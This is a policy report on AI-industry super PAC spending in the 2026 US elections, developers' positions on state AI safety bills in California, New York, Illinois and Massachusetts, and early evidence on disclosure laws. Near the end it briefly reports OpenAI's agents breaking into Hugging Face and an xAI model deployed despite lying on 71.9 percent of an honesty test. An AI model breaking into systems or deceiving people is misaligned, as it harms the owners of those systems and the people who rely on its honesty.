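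The lead committee collects most of the money and passes it to Think Big, which supports friendly candidates in Democratic races, and American Mission, which does the same in Republican ones. The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, runs issue campaigns and does not have to name its donors.

By early December 2026, the network's super PACs had reported raising $80.8 million. Andreessen Horowitz founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. These four people supplied about 93 percent of the disclosed money. The filings list Brockman, not OpenAI, as the donor, so the company can say it gave nothing, though trackers often group the gift under its name.

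The network's own totals are much higher. It said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS, and more than $140 million by the following April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The $125 million included money raised by affiliated nonprofits, which may explain part of the gap, but the public cannot check whether it does.

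The network spent $37.6 million on 50 races. Half of the money supported Republicans, 28 percent supported Democrats, and 22 percent opposed Democrats. Nearly all of the opposition spending targeted one candidate, Alex Bores.

Meta gave in its own name and focused on the states. San Francisco Public Press reports, citing Politico, that the company put $65 million into two super PACs. The American Technology Excellence Project received $45 million and a California committee received $20 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker. Meta also funds the committees Forge the Future in Texas and Making Our Tomorrow in Illinois.

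Little of this money had reached candidates by midyear. The tracker counted $1.9 million of Meta-backed spending through June 22. A Meta-backed group had spent more than $1.2 million on state races in Texas by April, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Federal filings do not cover state races, so later spending is harder to total. State races matter because state legislators write the transparency laws, and a sum that would be small in a U.S. Senate campaign can pay for much of a statehouse campaign.

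### Public First and Anthropic's gift

The main network on the other side, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has a similar structure. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, leads its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. By December 1, Jobs and Democracy PAC had spent $18.49 million on candidates. Defending Our Values had spent $7.88 million, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC*, which brings the total to $26.4 million.

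The network's three super PACs raised about $29.7 million by the end of September, not counting transfers among themselves. Public First Action, the nonprofit that controls the network, supplied about $24.3 million of that and does not have to say where it got the money.

Anthropic has disclosed its gifts to the nonprofit. It gave $20 million early in 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), and Gage puts the total at $40 million by November. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave its money on the condition that the group not spend it on elections. If that condition covered every gift and the group kept to it, the $24.3 million came from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify.

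However, the condition is weaker than it sounds, because a nonprofit that receives $40 million for advocacy can spend more of its other money on elections. Citation Needed describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder and reports that critics suspect the policies the network promotes would benefit the company's business. Public First's super PACs also disclose less about their donors than Leading the Future's do. About four-fifths of their money came through a nonprofit with mostly undisclosed donors, while named individuals gave nearly all the money that Leading the Future's committees reported.

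Six Anthropic employees also gave openly to the Public First super PAC. They supplied $3.15 million of the $4.91 million it raised by September 30, including $1 million from chief executive Dario Amodei, according to Transformer. Other donors it lists include a Google DeepMind employee, who gave $250,000, and someone at OpenAI, who gave $5,000, so workers at a company do not always share its leaders' politics.

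### The Bores race

In October 2025 Bores, the RAISE Act's Assembly sponsor, entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District, in Manhattan, where Representative Jerrold Nadler was retiring. Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign his bill. His opponents included Micah Lasher, Jack Schlossberg and George Conway.

Think Big's first ad, in December, attacked the RAISE Act. Dayen reported that it accused Bores of writing a bill that "hands AI to state regulators" and would lead to job losses in New York. Later ads criticized him for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, even though the venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder, was one of Leading the Future's donors. The change of subject was typical of both networks, which mostly left AI out of their 2026 primary ads and talked about immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according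 to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*.

Bores used the attacks in his own campaign, telling voters that the super PAC's founders wanted to "make an example" of him. In March, Public First Action released a poll that put him at 20 percent, one point ahead of Lasher, after Leading the Future's network had spent $1.95 million on attack ads. Public First Action argued that the ads had backfired, but Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that the other side also claimed success. The poll is weak evidence because a campaign group chose to publish it, and a one-point lead is effectively a tie.

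Spending rose steeply before the vote. On June 4, filings showed $4.17 million in spending against Bores and $5.50 million for him. The table gives the latest figures in Transformer's tracker for the two main spenders and the June 4 figures for two smaller groups.

| Group | Position | Reported spending | Main backers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Against Bores | $8.16 million | Leading the Future |
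| Jobs and Democracy PAC | For Bores | $15.03 million | Public First Action |
| You Can Push Back | For Bores | $1.90 million by June 4 | Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple |
| Dream NYC | For Bores | $581,549 by June 4 | Staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street |

Bores's supporters therefore spent at least $17.5 million, more than twice as much as Think Big. Bores still lost the June 23 primary, finishing second to Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

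Leading the Future did not celebrate, and the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin took its silence as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it," according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He may be right, but the super PAC also had good reason not to boast, because voters disliked it. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

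The result does not show whether the attacks on Bores worked. They may have cost him votes, but they certainly brought him attention and money that an ordinary state legislator would not have had. Leading the Future wanted to keep Bores, a prominent sponsor of AI legislation, out of Congress, and he lost, but the winner was not an opponent of regulation. Sledge suggests that the race made the industry more cautious. By that analysis's October count, the two networks had spent $21.3 million on Bores out of $50.7 million in all primaries, and then cut back sharply.

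### The November 2026 elections

Stan reports that AI super PACs on both sides spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. That is only about 2 percent of the nearly $4 billion that PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* counted in outside spending on primaries and decided general-election races.

Leading the Future mostly avoided close contests in the fall. The most its committees spent in one was about $5 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Gage lists two more candidates backed by the network who lost competitive House races, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. The network won in safe seats and ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money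 in politics was clearly not working.

The Democrats Public First backed did better than the Republicans. Every Democrat Gage lists won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, who was elected to the House from California. Most of the Republicans lost, including four who were defeated in November after Defending Our Values spent $4.2 million on them, more than half its total.

Smaller groups that were more hostile to the industry did best. Tech workers and Democratic organizers set up the Guardrails Alliance, which in October began a push against candidates backed by the AI industry, according to Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*. All five of its general-election targets lost, as did all six targets of Tomorrow Together, which Rob Flaherty, a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, helps lead.

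Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published by Transformer, concluded that industry groups had fallen flat while "safety PACs won big". The results support the first claim better than the second. Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive race that Leading the Future entered, while Gage counts three, but the network won none by either count. "Won big" fits the smaller safety groups but overstates the results of Public First, the largest safety network, because of its losses among Republicans.

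The Democratic landslide explains much of both records. WinSenate, a Democratic super PAC, put all of its $281.5 million in general-election spending behind winners, according to PaidForPolitics. SLF PAC, its Republican counterpart, put only 3 percent of its $345.1 million behind winners. In a landslide, a group's success rate mainly reflects which party it backed. Leading the Future spent more on Republicans than on Democrats, while Tomorrow Together and the Guardrails Alliance mostly targeted Republicans.

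Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that 56 percent of voters in one poll said AI and data centers had weighed heavily in their choice for Congress, but more cited issues such as government corruption and the cost of living. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

### Win-loss records and deterrence

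A super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would win anyway with small sums. Fairshake, the super PAC on which Leading the Future was modeled, claimed a success rate of about 92 percent in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. Counting only competitive races is more informative, but Leading the Future had just one to three of these in the general election, too few to separate its influence from the effect of the Democratic landslide.

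Spending on safe seats can still gain a group influence, because the winner knows who helped and may give the group a friendlier hearing when it asks for preemption. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups' spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote." The crypto industry's experience offers some support for this view. CNBC noted that a major stablecoin bill became law after Fairshake spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. But the industry also had a friendly president, so it is unclear how much the spending contributed.

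The threat of spending may matter more than any single election result. White argues that crypto groups get much of their leverage in Congress from lawmakers' fear of them. In 2024 Fairshake took credit for Senator Sherrod Brown's defeat in Ohio, which could serve as a warning to other members even in states where the group spent nothing. In 2026 the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep Brown from returning, and he won. Hashim expects a similar loss of fear to make Congress more willing to regulate AI.

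Legislators kept working on AI bills while the industry was spending on elections. Think Big was already attacking Gounardes's co-sponsor when he introduced his proposal to strengthen the RAISE Act in May 2026, and Pritzker signed SB 315 within two weeks of Bores's defeat. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his June race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PAC money, Axios reported. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill.

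But these are only the politicians whom the spending did not stop. A legislator who saw $8 million of attack ads against Bores and quietly dropped a draft bill would not appear in election filings or lists of wins and losses. Measuring that effect would require other evidence, such as the number of AI bills that legislators requested from their drafting offices but never introduced, or accounts from lawmakers who decided against filing one.

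## Where AI developers disagree about mandatory disclosure

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI backed rival bills in Illinois, and within weeks both supported the law the state passed instead. By then, few large developers publicly objected to publishing a safety framework. Developers disagreed about whether publishing one should protect a company from lawsuits, who should check it, and whether outsiders should test the models.

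### Positions on each bill

The table shows where six developers and one investor stood on five state bills. "Silent" means the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, lists the company as having no public stance. An asterisk marks a position known from someone else's account rather than from the company's own statement, letter or testimony. "Not recorded" means the public accounts don't give a position, though the company may have taken one.

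| | SB 1047 (California, 2024) | SB 53 (California, 2025) | RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | SB 315 (Illinois, 2026) | Senate proposal (Massachusetts, 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Conditional support: chief executive's letter | Endorsed: company statement | Endorsed* | Endorsed: testimony and statement | Endorsed: official's post |
| OpenAI | Opposed* | Silent on the bill; letter sought an exemption | Not recorded | Endorsed: company statement | Opposed: letters and interview |
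| Google | Opposed* | No statement; TechNet opposed | No statement; an industry group opposed | Not recorded | Opposed* |
| Meta | Opposed* | Silent | No statement; three groups opposed | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Microsoft | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| xAI | Endorsed: Elon Musk's post | Silent | Silent | Not recorded | Not recorded |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Not recorded | Opposed* | No statement; American Innovators Network opposed | No statement; American Innovators Network opposed | Not recorded |

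Most of the entries for 2024 and 2025 come from the institute, which does not track Microsoft or Andreessen Horowitz, so a blank in either company's row is weak evidence that it said nothing. WIRED reports Anthropic's support for the New York law. *Anthropic backs California’s AI safety bill SB 53, breaking with tech opposition* lists Andreessen Horowitz among the bill's opponents, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports Google's position on the Massachusetts bill.

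Some of these labels can mislead. The institute treats Meta as an opponent of the RAISE Act because of Meta's ties to Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and CCIA, but Tech:NYC had asked for a milder bill rather than a veto. Musk's post supporting SB 1047 was personal, and xAI took no position on the two bills that followed. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 asking for their views on SB 53, and most companies then stayed neutral, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*.

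Anthropic supported SB 1047 only after helping to change the bill. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Wiener revised the text partly on the company's advice and dropped a proposed government oversight committee. Chief executive Dario Amodei then wrote in a letter that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. A year later he told KQED, in *SF’s Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, that Anthropic had had "mixed feelings" because the bill's precise tests might have gone out of date quickly.

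### What the rival Illinois bills would have done

State Senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444 on February 4, 2026. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) describes the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI". Under the bill, a developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms caused by its model, unless the developer had caused them intentionally or recklessly.

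Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The bill covered models trained with more than $100 million of computing, Quartz (2026) reported. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or making a suitable agreement with a federal agency, and the whole Act would lapse if the federal government adopted overlapping rules.

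In an ordinary negligence case, carelessness is enough to make a developer liable. Under SB 3444, a developer that had published its two documents would have been liable only if it acted "intentionally or recklessly." If it carelessly released a model that a stranger then used to help make a chemical weapon, it would have owed the victims nothing.

*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) cites two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that a company's state of mind typically does not matter when it does something highly dangerous, and that proving intent in a case about AI would be very hard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible". The bill also had no means of enforcing the safety plan.

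OpenAI supported SB 3444 in testimony and in a statement to the press. Its spokesperson Jamie Radice said approaches like the bill's reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, although its liability shield would have protected Anthropic too. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would have remained liable for reckless and deliberate harm and for smaller accidents.

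Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, by State Senator Mary Edly-Allen. It would have required frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and chatbot companies with at least $25 million, to publish and follow a public safety and child protection plan. Frontier developers would have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone's life was at risk. Chatbot companies would have had to report incidents involving children. According to Munis, a developer would also have been liable if its model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic's bill would thus have added new liability claims for children, whereas OpenAI's would have taken away claims that victims already had.

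### How both companies came to support SB 315

Neither bill passed. In May, Edly-Allen moved her support to SB 315, which followed two long hearings on nearly four dozen AI bills and private talks with companies and advocates. Anthropic and OpenAI had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. According to *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), Edly-Allen said she switched because of "recommendations and red lines" that came up in the talks. She did not say whose red lines they were.

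SB 315 had no liability shield and no child protection plan, so each company accepted a bill without a main feature of the one it had backed. In return, OpenAI got a bill that closely matched the California and New York laws. Its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, said the three states were "helping to create a de facto nationwide approach". Anthropic got a requirement for outside audits, which California had removed from SB 53.

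Both companies supported SB 315 by its first committee hearing, on May 13, so the later amendments were not the reason for their support. Those amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit should cover and how to protect confidential information. Schweikert (2026) reported in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* that these changes answered some remaining concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, an advocacy group. Legislators also moved the start of the audits to 2028 and clarified that private citizens cannot sue under the Act. A company worried about lawsuits would value that last change, although it offers far less protection than SB 3444.

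The trade groups continued to oppose the bill. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee on May 20 that it would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress also argued that the audits were premature. Google has belonged to all three but made no recorded statement of its own. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the audits.

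SB 315 passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0. Andreessen Horowitz had funded groups on both sides. The American Innovators Network opposed the bill, while Leading the Future's nonprofit, Build American AI, announced its support after the bill had passed. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* pointed out the late timing. Build American AI's support could no longer affect the vote, but it could help Leading the Future's network look less hostile to regulation.

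### OpenAI's path from opposition to "reverse federalism"

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that requirements such as third-party evaluations and incident reports would hinder innovation. In March 2025 it proposed to the White House that companies receive "liability protections including preemption from state based regulations" on the security of frontier models if they voluntarily let a federal group review their models, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said companies should not have to go through "the state stuff". In a letter quoted by Fortune (2025), he argued that "overly burdensome state laws" would help China.

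That August, with SB 53 pending, Lehane wrote to Newsom. OpenAI took no position on the bill but asked California to treat companies that followed federal or international frameworks as complying with the state's rules. *The Safe Harbor Trap*, a critique of the letter, called this an attempt at "regulatory arbitrage", in which a company chooses the most convenient set of rules and uses it to avoid the others.

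OpenAI changed its tone in April 2026, when Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified to an Illinois Senate committee. She said the federal government was still best placed to lead on frontier safety, but added that Illinois, California and New York could adopt aligned rules and so "help create a de facto national direction of travel" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). OpenAI was still supporting SB 3444 before the same committee at the time, although reporters later quoted her remark in stories about SB 315, which makes it sound like early support for that bill. Her remark committed the company to state laws that matched one another, but those laws could have set either weak or strict requirements.

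The larger change came in May, when OpenAI disowned the central provision of SB 3444, a bill that Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI had called a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability shield. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, she explained that OpenAI had been "silent" on that part of the bill and that some people had mistaken this for an endorsement. This is hard to accept, because the shield was the main thing SB 3444 did, the bill's sponsor described it as OpenAI's initiative, and the company had asked the federal government for liability protection a year earlier.

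Even so, OpenAI's support for SB 315 was a concession, because the company appears not to have endorsed third-party audits in a state bill before. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that has often criticized OpenAI, said he was pleasantly surprised, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy*.

Lehane calls the new strategy "reverse federalism", in which enough states pass matching laws to create a national standard in practice if Congress does not act. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) accepted three duties as the core of such laws: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. OpenAI had argued against two of these, incident reports and outside checks, in 2024. He wanted federal experts, rather than states, to manage national security risks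 and "conduct highly technical reviews".

Meanwhile, OpenAI's president was helping to fund Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state AI laws. Stan (2026) points out this tension in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. The two efforts can be reconciled, because matching state laws give OpenAI a single set of rules to follow while Congress is deadlocked and a ready model for a federal law afterward.

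### The split over testing models in Massachusetts

The agreement between Anthropic and OpenAI lasted about two months. In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. The rules would require outside evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models at least every 120 days and publish their findings, though the state could not use the findings to halt development. A separate annual review would check compliance, as in Illinois.

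Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country" (Ryan, *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, 2026). It also paid for a poll in which 75 percent of the state's voters supported the rules (GBH, *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate*, 2026). Fernandez told WIRED that transparency and self-reporting "are no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems.

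OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts rules. OpenAI wrote to the bill's negotiators on August 18 and 19, asking them to copy Illinois instead, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026). Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy, told Ryan that the reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect people against the dangers legislators feared. He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart every few months. The comparison makes the Illinois audit sound more thorough than it is, because the auditor has to check only whether the company followed its own plan.

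On September 9, OpenAI endorsed four California bills, including SB 813, which Forkast describes as mandating independent AI risk assessments, and AB 1405, on standards for AI auditors. If that description is right, OpenAI supported something in California close to what it was resisting in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the bill without any AI rules. According to Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, negotiators were still at work in early December and have until January 5, 2027.

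### Explaining the disagreements

Disclosure is a small burden for the largest developers. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), reporting on Amodei's letter, noted that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already using safety protocols of the kind SB 1047 required. In December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic became the first major technology company to release a plan for complying with it. The small burden helps explain why the big developers did not fight SB 53 hard in their own names, but not why Anthropic endorsed the bill and Google and OpenAI did not.

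Fear of lawsuits better explains why companies responded differently to the bills. SB 1047 would have held companies liable for catastrophic harm, which Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* calls its most controversial provision, and OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Wiener left liability out of SB 53, and none of the three publicly opposed that bill under its own name. SB 3444 is more direct evidence, because OpenAI was willing to support its exchange of more disclosure for less liability. In his letter, by contrast, Amodei counted the link between a developer's liability and its safety protocol among the benefits of SB 1047.

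But SB 1047 also contained a release ban and a shutdown requirement, so the two California bills differed in more than liability. Liability also does not explain the fight over audits in Illinois. It could matter in Massachusetts, where a published finding that a model was dangerous might help a future plaintiff prove that the developer knew. OpenAI has not given that as a reason.

Meta's record probably has more to do with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer cannot recall downloaded copies or control what other people do with them. It can publish a safety plan as easily as any other company, but it would struggle to shut a model down completely or to answer for modified versions. Meta lobbied against SB 1047, which required a shutdown capability, and took no position on SB 53, which had no such requirement. It had also sought to exempt open-source systems from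 the European Union's AI Act. Andreessen Horowitz would share this concern if its startups build on open models. The concern explains less about OpenAI and Google, which opposed SB 1047 even though they sell access to their leading models without releasing the weights.

Reputation best explains the timing of OpenAI's moves. The company disowned the liability shield about a month after it drew public outcry. It endorsed the California bills two months after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Forkast concluded that the break-in had sped up OpenAI's change of policy. Transformer suggested that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". Anthropic presents itself as the safety-minded developer, so openly opposing a popular safety bill would hurt its reputation more than Google's.

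Sincere views about risk are harder to detect because a company can also profit from them. They are most credible when a company supports something that would make it give up money or protection. Anthropic did so when it opposed the Illinois shield, SB 3444, and when it backed Massachusetts evaluations that would apply to its own models about three times a year. But experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, so Anthropic risked little by opposing it, and the Massachusetts findings could embarrass a developer but could not stop a release. OpenAI's objection may also be sincere, because if defenders need the strongest models quickly, delaying them for testing carries a safety risk too.

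### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when companies bend public rules to their own benefit, for example by supporting a rule that costs their rivals more than it costs them. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

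Amodei had addressed the point a month earlier, when Anthropic endorsed SB 53. He told KQED that the bill struck a good balance partly because it treated large and small companies differently. He added that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors, or even be accused of it.

The text of the laws supports him on startups. The costly duties in all three apply only to large frontier developers, and a startup that builds a product on someone else's model has no duties at all. Opponents have made the same mistake about other bills. The Chamber of Progress said the RAISE Act would "be an eviction notice" for New York's AI startups, but as Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* noted, the bill covered only companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing.

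A disclosure law that exempts startups still applies to Anthropic's larger rivals. SB 53 turned practices that Anthropic already followed into duties for OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic sees this as a merit of the law. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic argued the law would keep companies' transparency commitments from being "abandoned quietly". A company would want such a rule if it feared that competitors would cut corners on safety, or that they would save money by doing so.

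Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is therefore poor evidence for either reading. The changes it requested in private would be better evidence. A company seeking regulatory capture would probably ask for thresholds low enough to cover startups, or for requirements based on its own procedures. A company worried mainly about risk would accept duties it did not already meet, and would keep supporting them when they delayed its products. Anthropic's comments on drafts of SB 53 and a record of who drew which red lines in Illinois would help distinguish the two, but neither is public.

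In October 2026, Politico obtained a confidential federal AI bill that Anthropic had drafted and was showing to members of Congress. The draft would have preempted some state AI laws and let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It included independent evaluators but allowed developers to pay them. Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the company's business interests seemed to have won out over its safety concerns.

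Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and left out some things the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then said it would revise the text.

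The draft is evidence of a different kind of self-interest from the one Sacks alleged. He accused Anthropic of seeking heavy rules to burden smaller competitors, whereas its critics in October accused it of seeking rules too light to restrain any large developer, which would have helped OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic. Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported that the company had urged Congress in June not to block state laws unless a "rigorous" federal law replaced them. If the revised draft overrode evaluations like those in Massachusetts and replaced them with weaker ones, Anthropic would be giving up at the federal level what it has campaigned for in that state.

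## Objections to mandatory disclosure and the first year of evidence

Some objections to mandatory disclosure apply to both state and federal rules. Critics argue that such rules expose trade secrets, compel speech, reward vague promises, rely on auditors who do not yet exist, and require effort without reducing risk. California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and its first eleven months provide some evidence on most of these arguments.

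### Trade secrets and security

A useful safety framework describes how a company tests its models, what would lead it to withhold one, and how it protects the model weights. Competitors could copy the testing methods, and someone trying to steal the weights could learn which defenses to expect. If so, publishing the most informative frameworks would also do the most damage.

State legislators dealt with this problem by letting developers redact anything that would endanger trade secrets or security. Developers must keep the full version and describe what they removed as far as they safely can. For example, a company could publish its conclusion that a model gives little help with biological weapons but leave out the test questions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and commitments, notes that developers often publish their safety plans in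 redacted form.

California exempts the most sensitive documents from public records requests: incident reports, employees' reports and summaries of risk from internal use. Officials may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but they must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

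Redaction meets most of the objection, but developers decide what to remove, so they can easily hide too much. Only Illinois routinely gives an outsider, the auditor, access to the full version, starting in 2028. Secrecy also limits what officials can do with the reports. Arnold and Llerena argue in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that assessments of unreleased models are perhaps the most likely source of information relevant to national security, yet some state laws restrict agencies from sharing them.

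### Compelled speech and xAI's lawsuit

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as suppress it, and companies can invoke it too. One objection is that a disclosure law forces a company to talk about a contested subject on the state's terms.

The main court test so far concerns a different California law, AB 2013, which covers training data. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and it took effect on the same day as SB 53. Developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets used for any generative AI system made available since January 2022, and the summary must cover 12 categories of information, according to Goodwin (2026).

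Elon Musk's company xAI sued on December 29, 2025, to have AB 2013 struck down, arguing that the law compels speech and takes the company's trade secrets without compensation. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the complaint's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In January, xAI asked the court to block enforcement during the case and argued that the law was also unconstitutionally vague, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026).

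On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's training data disclosure law, PPC Land (2026) reports, so the law stayed in force. xAI had to show that it would probably win the case, and the judge found that it had not. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. But the ruling did not settle the constitutional dispute, and the judge wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026).

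xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, where the case was pending in July 2026. That month a free-speech organization, the Knight First Amendment Institute, filed a brief on California's side. In Knight First Amendment Institute's account of the brief, governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

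OpenAI and Anthropic posted their training data summaries and did not sue, according to Sokhansanj, who wrote about the case for the legal research group LawAI. Their compliance weakens xAI's claim that the law destroys trade secrets, although a company can protect its secrets by posting a summary that reveals very little.

Sokhansanj expects xAI's arguments to reappear in challenges to other transparency laws. The trade-secret argument would be harder to make against SB 53, which allows developers to redact trade secrets. The speech argument might be easier, because SB 53's assessments of catastrophic risk involve judgment and opinion, while AB 2013's lists of datasets are factual. California could reply that SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds and describe them in its own words. A Ninth Circuit ruling on AB 2013 would therefore influence a case about SB 53 but probably not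 decide it.

### Vague promises

SB 53 lets the attorney general fine a large developer for breaking its own framework. Precise promises are easier to enforce than vague ones, so a cautious company lawyer would remove the specifics, and the resulting documents would be less informative than those companies used to publish voluntarily. Nothing in SB 53 directly prevents this. The California State Assembly analysis notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

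xAI's published framework supports this objection. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls it "barebones" and says it describes the company's risk management only in cursory and general terms. Bullock sees no realistic way for California to make xAI match the detail that its competitors usually provide.

An earlier xAI framework contained at least one precise rule. According to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the August 2025 version barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, whose rate was 71.9 percent. xAI said the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding.

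In August 2025 that decision had no legal consequences. Under SB 53, breaking the same rule could cost a company up to $1 million, which would give it a reason either to follow the rule or to delete it. But xAI's habit of writing thin documents predates the law. Its first draft, from February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, consisted largely of placeholders.

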